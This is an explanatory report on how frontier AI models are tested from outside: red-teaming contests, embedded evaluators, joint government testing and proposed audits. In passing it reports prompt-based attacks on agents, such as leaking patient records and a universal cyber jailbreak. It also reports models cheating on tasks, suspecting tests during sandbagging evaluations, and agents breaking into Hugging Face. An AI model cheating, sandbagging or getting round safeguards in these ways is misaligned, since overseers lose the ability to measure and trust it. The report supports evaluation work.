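The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran on Gray Swan's website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The models acted as agents in 44 invented settings with simulated tools. In one, participants tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. The organisers hid the models' names. Participants could attack several models that were not yet on sale.

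About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, including repeated successes against every model. AI judges scored the attempts, and AISI's experts handled difficult appeals. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attempt, excluding the cost of the models and the judging.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that were not in the contest. Most of these models broke nearly all their rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on another's, which a developer would miss by testing only its own product. The organisers planned to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private. Their paper also includes a few successful attacks, which helps both developers who want to fix their models and anyone who wants to copy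 the attacks.

A crowd suits this kind of search because the 1.7 million failed attempts do not hurt the search. But they are weak evidence about a model's upper limit, because participants may not have tried hard at any one task. Some prizes went to the people who broke the most agents or broke them fastest, so a participant who got stuck had good reason to try an easier target. The tasks also required little capability from the models. An agent can reveal a medical record by using a tool it already has, which is far easier than finishing a cyber range such as "The Last Ones".

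Even the ranking of models is uncertain. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practiced, so it may look weaker than it was.

OpenAI's own contest gave participants much deeper access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, when the company released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new problems in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. That model runs on an ordinary laptop with enough memory. Contestants had the weights, so they could do anything to the model that an attacker could.

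MCML, a German research centre, reports in *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) that the challenge had over 5,900 participants and ranked over 600. Most people who joined probably never submitted anything, though teams may account for some of the gap. The centre's team reached the top 20 with work on weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning. Another entrant, ndurner, says in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that they received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging by a model that seems to notice it is being evaluated.

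This contest didn't measure an upper limit either. It covered only the smaller model, while OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible used the larger one. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the prizes were for "novel" vulnerabilities, so contestants had little reason to check one another's findings. Because the contest opened on release day, nothing it found could change the weights people had already downloaded.

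### Testers the company chooses

Developers pick a few outside organisations to run tests before release, and these organisations have tried to agree on minimum terms. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation groups, issued a standard called AEF-1. According to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, it covers access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should step aside. The standard calls for "sufficient technical access", but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which kind of access each test needs. A developer could therefore offer a week of prompting and claim that this is sufficient.

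SecureBio aims to follow the Forum's guidelines. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods, tried several versions of the model and published a full report.

Chosen testers have found things that an ordinary customer would probably have missed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives three examples. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after its staff read the runs and threw out successes the model had achieved by cheating. In a sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, Apollo Research read the model's reasoning and found that in 52% of samples it showed clear signs of suspecting a test. AISI's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI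 had given them.

OpenAI now asks outsiders who measure its models' abilities to include at least one run in Codex, its own coding tool. This should prevent some low scores caused by a poor harness, but any flaw in Codex would affect all of those runs in the same way.

Testing just before release can still come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. The argument is strong because the agents that broke in ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

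Both companies have responded by letting evaluators work inside their offices. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They include Transluce, which published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research, which set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

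| Evaluator | Host | Size and length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | Yes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Two reports, with their limits explained |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
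| METR | OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | – |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | Monitoring training by reading model internals | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The publication terms matter as much as the access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that apply to Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, which is valuable because it shows them where evidence is missing.

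Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement looks more generous, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and can use internal tools.

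Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether anyone would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI's pilots don't measure how well a model could help someone build a weapon, so specialists such as SecureBio still have to test that.

### Z.ai's two-week preview

Z.ai used its preview of GLM-5.3 to give defenders a head start. Accounts differ on whether anyone besides the selected partners could use the model in those two weeks. Axios reported that only the partners could, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for subscribers and for Z.ai's API at launch.

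The preview was clearly useful, since the partners found thousands of flaws in other people's software. But two weeks is a short time to repair them. If the partners had reported every flaw on the first day with the usual 90-day deadline, software makers would have had 76 days left when the weights were due. Z.ai also chose the partners, so the makers of 269 software projects depended on those partners to warn them.

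OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking, and can keep this rule indefinitely. An open-weight developer can only delay release. A three-month preview would help defenders much more, though a company whose rivals release a new model every few weeks would be reluctant to wait that long. Z.ai doesn't seem to have said what finding would have made it cancel the release.

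### Governments testing together

When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, they saved effort and published within a week. However, a joint assessment gives readers only one result, without the cross-check that the institutes' separate tests of GLM-5.2 provided. Joint testing makes most sense when access is brief, as it was with Kimi K3, or when one institute lacks a skill that the other has.

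Institutes can also help one another and outsiders by publishing more. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being as open as possible by default and giving enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. The AI Security Institute summarises the exceptions as sensitive data on weapons and hacking, and what evaluators have learned about jailbreaks.

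A biology working group organised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, is trying to make different groups' results comparable without exchanging secrets. According to NTI (2026), the working group uses only public information and general discussion, and reviews its papers before circulating them. This lets people from many countries take part, but the working group can't compare unpublished results, which may be the most important ones.

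The European Union has gone furthest in writing outside evaluators into law. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate general-purpose models itself or use outside evaluators. Academics have no such legal power when a developer refuses their requests. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a body to vet these evaluators, review them regularly and audit their methods, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American companies. No results from an Article 92 evaluation seem to be public yet, so it is too early to judge how well the power works.

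### Testing without handing over the weights

A developer that worries about theft can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers request activations or further training through a special interface. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards from other industries, including temporary accounts, logs of everything the tester does, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away.

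This protects the developer more than the tester, whose private questions still pass through the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are especially weak at protecting testers. A developer that saw the questions could adjust a filter to catch them, which would spoil later tests.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In principle, it could protect both the developer's weights and the tester's questions. Each side sends in its material encrypted, and both approve the program that will run. The chip then releases only the results they agreed on, with a signature showing that the approved program produced them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical alternative, could show that a score came from a particular model without revealing the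 weights.

Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues write that such tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

An enclave that released only a final score would also hide errors such as the Japanese institute's harness fault, which staff found by reading the logs. The two sides could agree to release the logs too, but logs contain the model's answers and often the questions, which the two sides wanted to protect.

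NIST is trying a simpler way to keep the questions secret. Its programme tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way (NIST, 2026). NIST says the first three tasks are in image analysis, so the programme doesn't yet test for dangerous capabilities. A similar service for hacking or biology would let a university test an open model without receiving the secret questions.

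### What each tester stands to gain

Companies know their models best and have the most to lose from a bad test result. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when that is. Companies also respond to whatever tests reward, and keeping a test's details secret changes this less predictably than one might expect. When Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market, hiding a benchmark's details brought its scores closer to customers' satisfaction in most cases but moved them further away in a few. A simulation can only suggest that this might happen in a real market.

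Contractors depend on the company to invite them back. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that a company creates a conflict of interest when it commissions and pays an evaluator. Even if the evaluator takes no money, the company can still control access and may restrict publication. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and company staff may overlook the same things, because they often know each other and think alike about AI risk.

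Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this case against METR, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This last problem is the most serious because METR can disclose its social ties and hire more people, but can't guarantee its own continued access to Anthropic.

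How evaluators are paid may be easier to fix. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading companies to pay into a common fund for assessments. If someone other than the companies chose the evaluators, an evaluator would no longer lose its next contract for writing a critical report. But the proposal would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, and a fund would not improve evaluators' access.

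Government testers don't need a company's fees, but their ministers may want a foreign model to look dangerous or a domestic one to look safe. Ministers can also delay a result, as reportedly happened with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek-R1.

Academics depend less on either, and finding a problem that a company missed helps their reputations. But their careers depend on new results, so a paper that introduces a test helps a young researcher more than the tenth report applying that test to the latest model. This may be why universities wrote the main cyber tests used on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 but ran none of the assessments compared earlier. Funding repeated tests, or giving credit for them in hiring, would help more than another contest to find new flaws.

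### The audit proposal of January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors to check whether AI companies' safety and security claims are true. Much like financial auditors, they would see confidential information, interview staff and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits (*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*).

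Auditors would examine a whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes decisions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions change. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while directors and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors rely less on what the company says and look more at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which they can't do at AAL-1.

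To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit with government backing could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want a safe harbor for good-faith work. They are less definite about who should pay auditors, but call for urgent study of alternatives to payment by the audited company.

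The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, which could all gain work from mandatory audits. The proposal therefore deserves careful examination, though people who have tried to test AI companies' models are also well placed to know what goes wrong.

Kalkar and colleagues think much of this field concentrates too heavily on leading developers and catastrophic risks, and neglects the hospitals, employers and public agencies that use AI. In their view, an independent finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, never to a whole company. They are surely right for someone choosing software to screen job applicants, because a good report on the developer reveals little about how the software treats applicants. For dangerous capabilities, though, auditing the whole company has a clear advantage. Before the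 Hugging Face break-in, an auditor could have found out that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on its cyber tests, which a test of the model could not have revealed.

Another objection is that voluntary audits last only as long as the company wants them. Some American states have begun to legislate. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits for catastrophic risks by competent, financially independent auditors. California's new law creates a way to recognise independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them.

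Audits would help least with open-weight models. An auditor could check how a developer tested a model before release and whether the developer withheld any alarming findings, but the audit would not cover copies that others had retrained. To begin, the auditor would also need either the developer's consent or legal authority over the developer.
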